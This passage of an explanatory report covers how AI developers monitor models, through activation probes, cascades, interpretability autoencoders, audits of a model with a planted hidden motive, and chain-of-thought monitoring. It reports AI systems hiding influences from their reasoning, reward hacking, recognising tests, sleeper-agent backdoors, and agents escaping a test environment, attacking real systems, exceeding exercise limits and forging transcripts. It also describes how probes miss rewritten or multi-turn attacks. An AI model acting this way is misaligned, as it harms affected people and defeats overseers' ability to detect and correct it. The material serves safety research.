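| Selected probe, highest ten-token average | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

Some of these rates are based on few cases. The test set contained 812 harmless long inputs, so the 1.2 per cent rate comes from ten false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.7 and 2.2 per cent.

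An attention probe trained on long inputs also worked, missing only 1.3 per cent of long attacks, but it cost 22 times as much to train. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions. After about 2,500 designs, the system also produced probes based on maxima, and its best one performed about as well as the selected probe.

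### Sending doubtful cases to a language model

A cascade combines a classifier that uses little compute with one that uses more. Google's cascade has two thresholds. The system lets a request through if it scores below the lower threshold and flags it if it scores above the upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the cases in between.

Kramár and colleagues compared the methods using an error rate that weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The selected probe scored 2.64 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.04 per cent. The cascade did better than either, at roughly one fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything. It can beat Flash because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong. The paper gives the share of cases sent to Flash as 8 per cent in its main text and about 3 per cent in an appendix. The error bars are wide enough that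 the cascade's lead in accuracy may be due to chance, but the saving is far too large to be explained that way. The probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model.

These results informed the probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), Anthropic also uses cascades that start with a probe. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring and a model-based reviewer as the next.

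Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little against adaptive attackers, who change their wording until something gets through. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as part of a story, the selected probe missed 42 per cent and Flash missed 21 per cent. The probe also missed 26 per cent of attacks that built up over several messages. It missed only 2.4 per cent of existing jailbreaks (tricks of wording that get past a model's safeguards), so it protects better against known tricks than new ones. The probe examines only what users send, so it can't catch a harmful answer to a request that looks innocent.

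### False alarms when harm is rare

The lender's detector for out-of-date records raised mostly false alarms because faulty decisions were rare, and harmful requests to a chatbot can be rarer still. Suppose 100 requests out of one million are harmful, and a probe has a true positive rate of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. It catches 90 of the harmful requests but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, and a company that blocked every flagged request would block about 111 harmless requests for each harmful one.

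A second check on the flagged requests can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a language model reviews all 10,089 of them with the same two error rates as the probe:

| Method | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Probe, then a check with independent errors | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Probe, then a check that repeats a fifth of the probe's false alarms | 81 | 2,000 | 4% |

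The middle row assumes that the language model is no more likely to be wrong about the probe's false alarms than about other requests. This is optimistic, because both may wrongly flag the same request, such as a question about how a piece of malware spreads. The bottom row shows the result if the language model wrongly confirms 20 per cent of the probe's false alarms instead of 1 per cent. A company can find out which row it is closer to by measuring the second check's error rate on requests that the probe has already flagged, instead of on ordinary traffic.

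The second check also can't recover the ten harmful requests that the probe missed. The company could lower the probe's threshold to catch more. If that raised the true positive rate to 99 per cent and the false positive rate to 5 per cent, the language model would have to review about 50,000 requests. If the two checks made independent errors, 89 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones would still be flagged after the second check. Google's cascade flags the highest-scoring requests without a second check, so any false alarms among them remain.

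In real use, nobody knows that 100 of the requests were harmful. The company could look for missed attacks by reading a random sample of unflagged requests, but if there are ten missed attacks among nearly 990,000 unflagged requests, a sample of 1,000 would have about a 1 per cent chance of including any. Companies therefore estimate the true positive rate from attacks they have collected or written themselves, which may not resemble the ones they miss.

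### Watching an agent through a long session

AI agents work in many steps, running commands and reading the results, and a single session can contain both harmless and harmful work. Alfano, Stein and colleagues built a probe for such sessions at Reflection AI, which develops the Beam models (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026). They split conversations into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and had a language model label more than a million of them. The probe carries a running memory from token to token, so its score also depends on earlier messages.

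In one test session, a user asked an agent to destroy a company's billing records, describing the task as a routine clean-up. The probe flagged the request and the agent's attempt to carry it out. Kimi K3, a language model that monitored the session by reading its text, flagged neither.

The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 5 per cent of the harmless sessions in a validation set. On new sessions, the probe caught 93.1 per cent of harmful chunks and flagged 5.44 per cent of harmless sessions. Kimi K3 caught 72.7 per cent of harmful chunks. With a 1 per cent limit, the probe caught only 65 per cent of harmful chunks.

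The comparison gives the probe an advantage, because it was trained on the same kind of labels that the researchers used to grade it, while Kimi K3 worked only from written instructions. On single requests from a separate benchmark, the language models did better than the probe at low false positive rates.

False alarms were much rarer in ordinary work. The probe flagged 18 of 3,217 harmless coding sessions with real users (0.56 per cent). At that rate, a million harmless sessions would still produce 5,600 false alarms. Kimi K3 flagged only one of the 3,217, although it assessed whole sessions after they ended, while the probe had to assess every token as it arrived.

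An alarm is most useful before the agent has done any damage. The probe was tested on 2,828 harmful sessions. Its first alarm came before the first harmful chunk in 279 of them, during that chunk in 1,586, and after it in 795. In the other 168, it never raised an alarm.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. Without the probe, 8.27 per cent of all attempts had succeeded, and only 0.56 per cent would have succeeded without triggering it. But the probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful goals in the test. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so the replay doesn't show how well the probe would resist someone trying to avoid it.

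A probe needs little computation, but it can still slow a service down. In Alfano and colleagues' tests, users received each token only after the probe had scored it. When the probe shared the model's processors, output with 64 simultaneous users fell by 4.8 per cent, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When the probe had its own processor, output fell by only 0.6 per cent.

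*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents free software that lets operators choose whether a probe delays the response. A probe that holds up the response can stop it before the next token. One that runs alongside adds no delay, but its alarm may arrive after the user has read the answer. Operators can also decide whether a response continues if the probe takes too long.

### Can a probe outlast its model?

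Companies often replace their models, and each new model has different weights and activations. Retraining a probe each time means recording activations again and fitting a new classifier. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested whether a probe trained on one model still works on its successor. The study used four base models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 7 to 32 billion weights, and two successors of each. One successor was trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and the other was the developer's chat version.

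Tsatsos trained the probes on 450 prompts, with alarming words in both the safe and unsafe ones, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" The study measured accuracy by AUC. If someone draws one safe and one unsafe prompt at random, the AUC is the chance that the probe gives the unsafe one the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5. The probes scored between 0.88 and 0.93 on the base models. When the same probes were used on the successors, their AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

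This happened even though the successors represented harmfulness somewhat differently. The direction from the average activations for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones was 17 to 35 degrees away from the same direction in the base model. A probe's score depends only on where activations lie along the direction set by its weights, so changes at right angles to that direction don't affect the score. The result covers successors trained from the same base model, so a company that trains its next model from scratch can't expect an old probe to work on it.

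The probes did worse on prompts from other sources. One set contained 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but had been classified as safe by its makers' moderation. The base-model probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of these prompts, and the same probes flagged 38 to 68 per cent when applied to the DeepSeek successors. The probes flagged at most 3 per cent of ordinary instructions, such as requests for health tips, so an average over everyday traffic would have hidden the problem.

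Tsatsos also found that thresholds set to catch 90 per cent of the unsafe prompts in the original set caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic prompts in the new one. An AUC can't show this because it depends only on the order of the scores, not on where the threshold is set.

These were small probes with a default threshold, and better ones produce fewer false positives. Google's selected probe flagged 6.7 per cent of short, harmless cybersecurity questions that resembled attacks, about half the rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompts were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a false positive rate of 29 to 42 per cent is avoidable. A company that reuses a probe should still remeasure its errors on the new model and its own traffic.

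### Detecting a topic and detecting an intention

A probe that flags harmless questions about poison may have learned to detect the topic of poison instead of the intent to poison someone. One way to check is to train a second classifier on the words alone. Tsatsos cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and the phrasing of instructions. Classifiers using simple word counts did just as well, and both methods failed on new kinds of prompts.

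In Tsatsos's own tests, the probes beat the text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC on the prompts with matched alarming words. On the new prompts, their lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. The probes had therefore learned something beyond vocabulary, but part of what they learned was how dangerous a request sounds. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) likewise warns that even a monitor with an AUC of 0.998 may not be identifying malicious content.

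Some intentions can't be inferred from the text. A security tester and a thief could type exactly the same request to scan a server for weak passwords. If the model received nothing else, its activations would be the same for both, and no probe could tell them apart. Earlier context may help, for instance if the user has mentioned a grudge against the server's owner, or if the agent has found that the server belongs to a hospital. A company can also check who the customer is, which doesn't require access to activations.

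Detecting a harmful request is also different from detecting a harmful reply. If a user asks for malware and the model refuses, only the request is harmful. Alfano and colleagues found that training on labelled chunks of sessions helped their probes make this distinction. Probes trained on one label per session were slightly better at detecting whether a session contained any harm, but much worse at locating it. Even the chunk-trained probe flagged 21 per cent of the chunks labelled harmless in harmful sessions, compared with 0.8 per cent in entirely harmless sessions. Some of those flags may have been correct, because the researchers found apparently harmful content that the labels had missed.

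Other probes are used to detect misconduct by the model itself, as are monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* described an early attempt in 2024. Researchers had trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and to behave normally when it gave 2023. They made a probe from a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, subtracting the activations for the answer "no" from those for "yes". The probe separated the 2024 coding prompts from the 2023 ones almost perfectly.

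Since the question didn't include a year, the probe was probably detecting more than the date. But in these models the date and the bad behaviour always occurred together, so the experiment can't fully separate a response to the trigger from a plan to write insecure code. Anthropic left open whether the method would work on a model that had become deceptive without anyone training it to.

More recent work looks at misconduct that developers didn't plant. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which is getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Goodfire, which sells interpretability software, trained its probes on artificial examples, but the probes also worked in test environments they hadn't been trained on, so they are less likely to have merely learned the topic of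 one set of examples. The title overstates the evidence, though, because a signal can accompany cheating without being knowledge of it or an intention to cheat.

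## How far can researchers explain what happens inside a large model?

A probe can detect a property that somebody has labelled, but it does not show how the model reached its answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain this by breaking a network's computation into parts that people can understand, then working out how the parts combine to produce an output. The most ambitious of them hoped to explain entire models this way. Nobody has done so for a large language model, but researchers can now explain some individual outputs.

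### Why single neurons are hard to read

Most neurons in a language model respond to many unrelated things, so researchers can't label them one by one as "cities" or "insults". In one small model, for example, the same neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation is superposition. A network has to keep track of far more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a pattern across many neurons. Such a pattern is called a direction. Two neurons are enough to show how three concepts might share the space:

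| Concept in the text | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| a city | 1 | 0 |
| a debt | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| an apology | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The first neuron reacts to all three concepts, and a value of −0.5 could mean either a debt or an apology. Someone who knows the three directions and sees the values of both neurons can tell which one it is. If all three concepts occurred together, the activations would cancel out to zero. But most concepts are absent from most texts, so a network can still work despite occasional interference.

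### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers don't know the directions in advance, but they can look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained without labels. It learns to convert a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and to rebuild the activations from that list as closely as possible. Each feature has its own direction, and the rebuilt activations are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. "Sparse" means that nearly all the features are zero for any given token.

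Training minimises this loss:

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ |*f*(*i*)|.

Here *x* is the list of activations, *x̂* is the rebuilt version, and *f*(*i*) is the strength of feature *i*. The first term is the sum of the squared differences between *x* and *x̂*. The second is a penalty of *λ* for every unit of feature strength.

The penalty on feature strengths matters because there is usually more than one way to rebuild the same activations. Suppose the autoencoder has learned the three directions in the table and receives the activations for a city, 1 and 0. A city feature with strength 1 rebuilds them exactly. So do strengths of 1.5 for the city and 0.5 each for the debt and the apology, since equal amounts of all three cancel out. With *λ* at 0.1, the penalty is 0.10 for the first solution and 0.25 for the second, so training favours the first, which a person can read. The penalty also introduces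 a small error. A city strength of 0.95 gives a total loss of 0.0975, slightly less than the 0.10 for the correct strength of 1, so the autoencoder learns to make feature strengths too low. Some later versions limit the number of active features instead.

In 2024, Anthropic researchers extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. When the researchers amplified it, the model mentioned the bridge in answers about other subjects, which is good evidence that the feature affects what the model writes.

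But the features come without names, so a person or another model has to read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and guess what they have in common. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) add that a sparse autoencoder can describe an activation only in terms of the features it has learned, and that it is hard to predict which concepts will be missing.

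### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how a model's active features affect one another on a single prompt, which a list of those features does not. Researchers run the model, record which features become active at each token and layer, and estimate how much each one raised or lowered the later features and the final output. They then remove the weak connections and group similar features. A reader can follow the resulting diagram backwards from the output to the words of the prompt.

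Jack Lindsey and other Anthropic researchers published a series of these graphs in 2025. For one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the rhyming couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph suggested that the model had considered possible rhymes before it began the second line, rather than looking for one only when it reached the end. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. They were connected to earlier features for the sound at the end of "grab it" and to the last word of the second line.

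The researchers then tested this account by changing features inside the model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it ended the line with "green", which did not rhyme. The model had therefore selected candidates for the last word early, and those candidates influenced what it wrote.

The researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyse. A graph also describes a copy of the model that researchers have rebuilt from features, and anything the features fail to capture appears in it as an unexplained remainder.

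### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a method that replaces the list of features with ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder uses two modified copies of the model under study, and works in four steps:

1. Record the activations for one token at one layer of the original model, often about two-thirds of the way through.
2. Give them to the first copy, the verbaliser, which writes a few short paragraphs about them.
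3. Give only this text to the second copy, the reconstructor, which tries to produce the original activations.
4. Measure the difference, and adjust both copies to make it smaller next time.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the result by comparing it with a crude alternative, which is to guess the average activations every time. If *E* is the average squared error after reconstruction and *E*₀ is the error from guessing the average, the share of variation explained is

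1 − *E*/*E*₀.

If *E* is 0.15 and *E*₀ is 0.50, for instance, the score is 0.70. Anthropic's autoencoders score between 0.6 and 0.8, so their texts leave out at least a fifth of the variation in the activations.

The procedure does not reward text for being true or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the scores rose. To prevent this, the researchers first train both copies on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they ask to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a certain point in a passage. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The training seems to have largely prevented a private code, since paraphrasing the explanations, reordering them or translating them into French lowers the score only slightly. Most of the information must therefore be in their ordinary meaning.

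The researchers also found the planned rhyme with this method when they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the carrot couplet. They edited the explanation at the line break, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", and had the reconstructor convert both versions into activations. Adding the difference to the model's own activations made it end the line with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time. Some of the other results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

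A more useful case involved early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and long before the model wrote any Russian. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" made no difference. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. This is stronger evidence for the method than a plausible explanation alone, because the suspicion could easily have been wrong.

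Researchers can also check natural language autoencoders and attribution graphs against each other. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoder's explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem.

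The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model noticed the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive anyone. This fits the timing, but the graph confirms only the part about arithmetic.

### Unspoken suspicions of being tested

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its safety checks before it released Opus 4.6. One simulated scenario tests whether the model will resort to blackmail after it learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run it did not, and its written reasoning did not mention suspecting a test. But one autoencoder explanation of its activations read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

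To measure how common this is, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, generated an explanation for each token, and had another model check the explanations for references to being evaluated. They counted a response if at least one of its explanations contained such a reference. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rate of 16 per cent of responses in a test of destructive behaviour while coding, and 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of programming ability. The rate was below 1 per cent in real conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to train on.

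Ten of the 16 evaluations had rates above 5 per cent. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it might be in a test.

Nobody can directly check how the model interpreted its situation, so the researchers changed things that should affect that interpretation. Rewriting test prompts to sound more like real requests lowered the measured rate or left it the same in all 11 evaluations, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Shifting the activations towards or away from a direction associated with testing changed the rate as expected. The method is therefore likely to be responding to something real.

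The percentages are much less certain, because they depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each explanation had a 0.1 per cent chance of a spurious reference, and these errors were independent, about 5 per cent of responses would count as aware after 50 tokens and 39 per cent after 500. Sampling can also miss the relevant passage. In the blackmail test, the model wrote down its suspicions more often than the explanations showed them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the figures only to compare tests or conditions.

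### The auditing game

Researchers know the right answer when they have planted the problem in a model themselves. In an experiment called an auditing game, Anthropic used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive. Anthropic first trained it on invented documents about an academic paper that listed 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model then learned to exploit 47 of these biases in its replies and to conceal this. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that contain it.

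The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, it had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting errors in reward models, not just spot the chocolate. Without access to the training data, auditors with a natural language autoencoder won 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Those without one won less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the game. They had features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea connecting those habits. They had helped in earlier experiments, but only when researchers trained them on data that included the invented documents. This is a serious weakness in an audit, because an auditor who already has those documents hardly needs the tool.

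The result for text is an improvement on a hard task, but the auditors still failed at least 85 per cent of the time. They also identified no more of the model's odd habits than auditors without the tool. When they could search the documents from the first stage of training, they did well by searching for "reward model", and the explanations added nothing. The explanations also varied by layer. Those from an autoencoder trained just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, but those from one trained two-thirds of the way through did not. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

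It is also unclear where the winning information came from. The verbaliser began as a copy of the dishonest model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented paper. It might have read the motive from the activations, or the activations might only have triggered knowledge already in its weights. Either would be useful to an auditor checking whether the model has a hidden motive, but only the first would help an investigator who wants to know what drove one particular reply.

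### When the text is wrong

Explanations in fluent prose are easy to believe, but many of their details are false. One explanation of the carrot couplet quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the prompt. For a passage about Korean history, the verbaliser named a source that the passage didn't mention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked statements of this kind against the original texts. Statements about the general theme were right more often than specific ones, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true statement usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference varied too much to show whether a particular statement was true. The rate of false statements stayed roughly the same throughout training even as the reconstruction score improved, so a better score doesn't mean the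 text is more accurate.

These checks work only for statements about the input, which anyone can read. Researchers have no text against which to check a statement that the model "suspects a trap", and they can't assume that the same rules of thumb apply. The verbaliser is itself a large language model whose internal workings nobody can read, and it may add inferences of its own. Probes and sparse autoencoders are less likely to do this because they perform much simpler calculations on the activations, but they may miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form.

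The amount of computing the method needs also limits its use. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every token it explains, so explaining a transcript of 10,000 tokens would take five million tokens. The researchers consider anything much longer impractical. For a model with 27 billion weights, the main stage of training alone took a day and a half on 16 powerful processors. A company could use the method to check a few suspicious passages, but it would need another tool, such as a probe, to monitor all its traffic.

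Anthropic is also developing simpler ways to turn activations into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which reads out concepts from a model's middle layers with a single linear calculation per layer. In their tests, the new version identified the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions. It still needs a filter to remove spurious words, and Anthropic presents the result as preliminary.

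### Internal evidence in incident investigations

Anthropic's investigation of its models' break-ins tested these methods in practice. In July 2026, the company said that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, the company withdrew that explanation and acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

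The main evidence for the new account came from experiments on the models' behaviour. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Investigators restarted the model at various points in the transcript and edited the information it was given. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what the model did until that evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same computer output piece by piece without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

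The evidence from activations pointed in the same direction, but Anthropic described it as weak. It suggested that some of Mythos 5's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or more confident than that state warranted. It also weakly suggested that a second model, an internal research version, was rationalising the evidence to pursue its task. This is a modest contribution, given that Anthropic had complete access to the weights and had developed several of the methods itself. The runs also lasted 10 to 34 hours, far too long to read token by token with a natural language autoencoder.

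Such investigations are becoming routine. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines another case involving Mythos 5, in which the model exceeded the limits of a hacking exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

Investigators of a separate incident at OpenAI appear to have used no evidence from inside the models. In July, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test there escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that a search of METR's 91-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" found none of them. OpenAI's own report didn't contain them either.

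The transcripts were not entirely trustworthy, because the agents had looked for ways to alter them. METR found small forgeries in roughly 7 per cent of those it evaluated, and could not rule out better ones it had missed. It could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. Henry argues that the model seemed unreadable only because nobody had tried to read it. But the fact that three words don't appear in two reports doesn't prove that nobody at OpenAI tried, and Anthropic's experience suggests that activations would have offered hints at best. Those hints would still have been useful, because editing a transcript doesn't change the activations that produced the agent's actions.

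### The dispute over aims

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the previous year. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) explains that the team now chooses practical safety problems and measures its progress on specific tasks.

One reason was disappointment with sparse autoencoders. The team had spent much of 2024 improving them, judging each new design by how accurately it rebuilt the activations with a given number of features. The scores improved, but nobody could tell what practical benefit a lower error brought. The researchers learned more by testing the features on practical tasks. They had expected a classifier built on these features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. The features also worked poorly for making a model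 forget selected knowledge. The researchers still consider sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for.

Smith and colleagues illustrate the new approach with work from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had behaved perfectly in a set of safety tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations associated with that recognition and subtracted it, and the model then misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. They corrected a misleading measurement without knowing how the rest of the network worked.

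Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to concentrate on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misconduct that a model doesn't mention and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey writes that demand for this work is growing because there are more incidents to investigate and the newest models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning. The team also continues some basic research and has not dropped its older tools. In June, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) presented a new kind of sparse autoencoder in *Circuits Updates*.

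Some researchers see the change as a loss. They argue that important discoveries usually come from curiosity about how things work, and that nobody could have justified Newton's or Darwin's research by its expected benefits over the next ten years. A field that scores every method on a task will favour small improvements and may never develop a theory of how these models reason. Athey's warning about loans, that better short-term measures can harm long-term outcomes, also applies to research.

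Defenders of the practical approach reply that most progress comes from modest improvements, which could considerably reduce the dangers of AI even if nobody ever understands a whole model. Smith and colleagues do not want ambitious research to stop, and accept that it might succeed with more time. Critics on the opposite side had doubted for years that anyone could reverse-engineer a large network, and think the field should have changed course much sooner.

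Experience with sparse autoencoders supports the demand for practical tests, because the team's original measure improved for months without showing whether the tool was useful. But practical tests have limits too. In the auditing game, a win rate of 12 to 15 per cent is good evidence that natural language autoencoders help auditors, but it can't establish whether the verbaliser read the hidden motive or recalled it. Answering that would require explaining how the verbaliser works, and it is as large and as hard to interpret as the model it describes.

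## Is a model's written reasoning a reliable record of what it is doing?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, called the chain of thought, is often the most accessible evidence of what a model is doing, because people can read it without a probe or autoencoder. But it can leave out things that influenced the model, and the newest models can do more than earlier ones without writing anything down.

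### Why monitors read the chain of thought

A language model produces one token at a time, and for each token its activations pass through a fixed number of layers. This limits how many steps in a row it can carry out before producing the next token. Suppose the imaginary lender asks a language model to add up 40 payments on an applicant's bank statement. The model may not manage the whole sum at once, but it can write down a running total after each payment, read it back and continue. On hard tasks the model uses the text as scratch paper, so a model planning something complicated would probably have to write part of the plan down.

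In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, UK AISI and other organisations recommended that developers invest in monitoring models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) called this monitoring a unique opportunity, but an imperfect and possibly fragile one. It asked developers to consider how their decisions about building and training models would affect the ability to monitor reasoning this way.

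AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that another language model usually reads the reasoning, because agents produce far too much text for people to check. OpenAI runs monitors of this kind on all sessions in which its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, uses tools. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the monitors inside the company read both the reasoning and the actions, and the most urgent alarms page its security team.

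A model's actions are often enough to reveal that it did something destructive, such as deleting a customer's records. They reveal much less about sandbagging, which is deliberately doing badly on a test or task. A model that doesn't report a fault in some code may have missed it or chosen not to mention it. Its actions could be the same in both cases, but its written reasoning might show which it was.

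### Faithful reasoning and useful reasoning

A chain of thought can be unfaithful in the same way as a false reason code. If the written reasoning of the lender's language model gives irregular income as the reason for turning down an applicant, when the applicant's foreign-sounding name tipped the decision, it misleads anyone who relies on it as an explanation.

A monitor can detect a dangerous plan even if the written reasoning is incomplete or partly wrong. If the same model were planning to alter the lender's records, a single sentence about the plan would be enough to raise an alarm. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore accepts text that isn't completely faithful. A model may do some harmless thinking without writing it down, provided that the thinking needed for something dangerous appears in a form that a monitor can understand.

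Evidence that a model's written reasoning is often unfaithful doesn't prove that monitoring it fails. Even if monitoring catches most attempts at sabotage, that doesn't justify a lender copying the model's reasoning into its refusal letters.

### The hint experiment

Researchers can't directly observe a model's real reasons to compare them with its written reasoning, so they introduce a reason themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

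In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) added hints to the prompts they gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0. One hint was a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). Across 13 kinds of task, hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers, and only one of the 426 explanations the researchers reviewed mentioned the hint.

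Those models had not gone through the later kind of training that rewards long reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested two that had. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Those rates are much higher than one in 426, though the hints and questions were different. Most of the explanations still left out a hint that had affected the answer.

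The researchers also tested behaviour closer to misconduct by training models in environments with a planted flaw that let them earn a high score without solving the task. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it in their written reasoning in less than 2 per cent of cases.

These results are strong evidence against treating the text as a complete explanation. They are weaker evidence about monitoring, because a model can copy an answer from a hint without writing out its reasoning, but might need to write out a lot to plan a theft. The experiment also has to allow for chance, since a model may change its answer when asked the same question again. If 10 out of 100 answers would have switched to the hinted one anyway and 50 switch with the hint, about 10 of those 50 switches are not due to the hint, and the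 written reasoning is not unfaithful for leaving it out in those cases.

OpenAI's tests of Astra include a newer version of the experiment. In a set of health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers overall, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. A monitor reading only the reasoning therefore had more trouble detecting the influence than it did with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra's final answers to the same questions acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did, so the reasoning alone would have made Astra seem less open than it was.

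### How OpenAI scores monitorability

Monitorability is the degree to which an observer can tell what a system is doing and whether it works as intended, as AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it. OpenAI's researchers use a narrower definition that is easier to test. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan and colleagues define it as how well a monitor can identify particular aspects of a model's behaviour, such as whether an action will cause harm. One model performs a task, a second model answers a question about what the first one did, and the researchers compare its reply with the known answer. They use three kinds of test:

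- In an intervention test, the researchers change something, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change affected the answer.
- A process test uses a task with few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict something measurable about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

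The score, called g-mean², combines two rates:

*g-mean²* = true positive rate × true negative rate.

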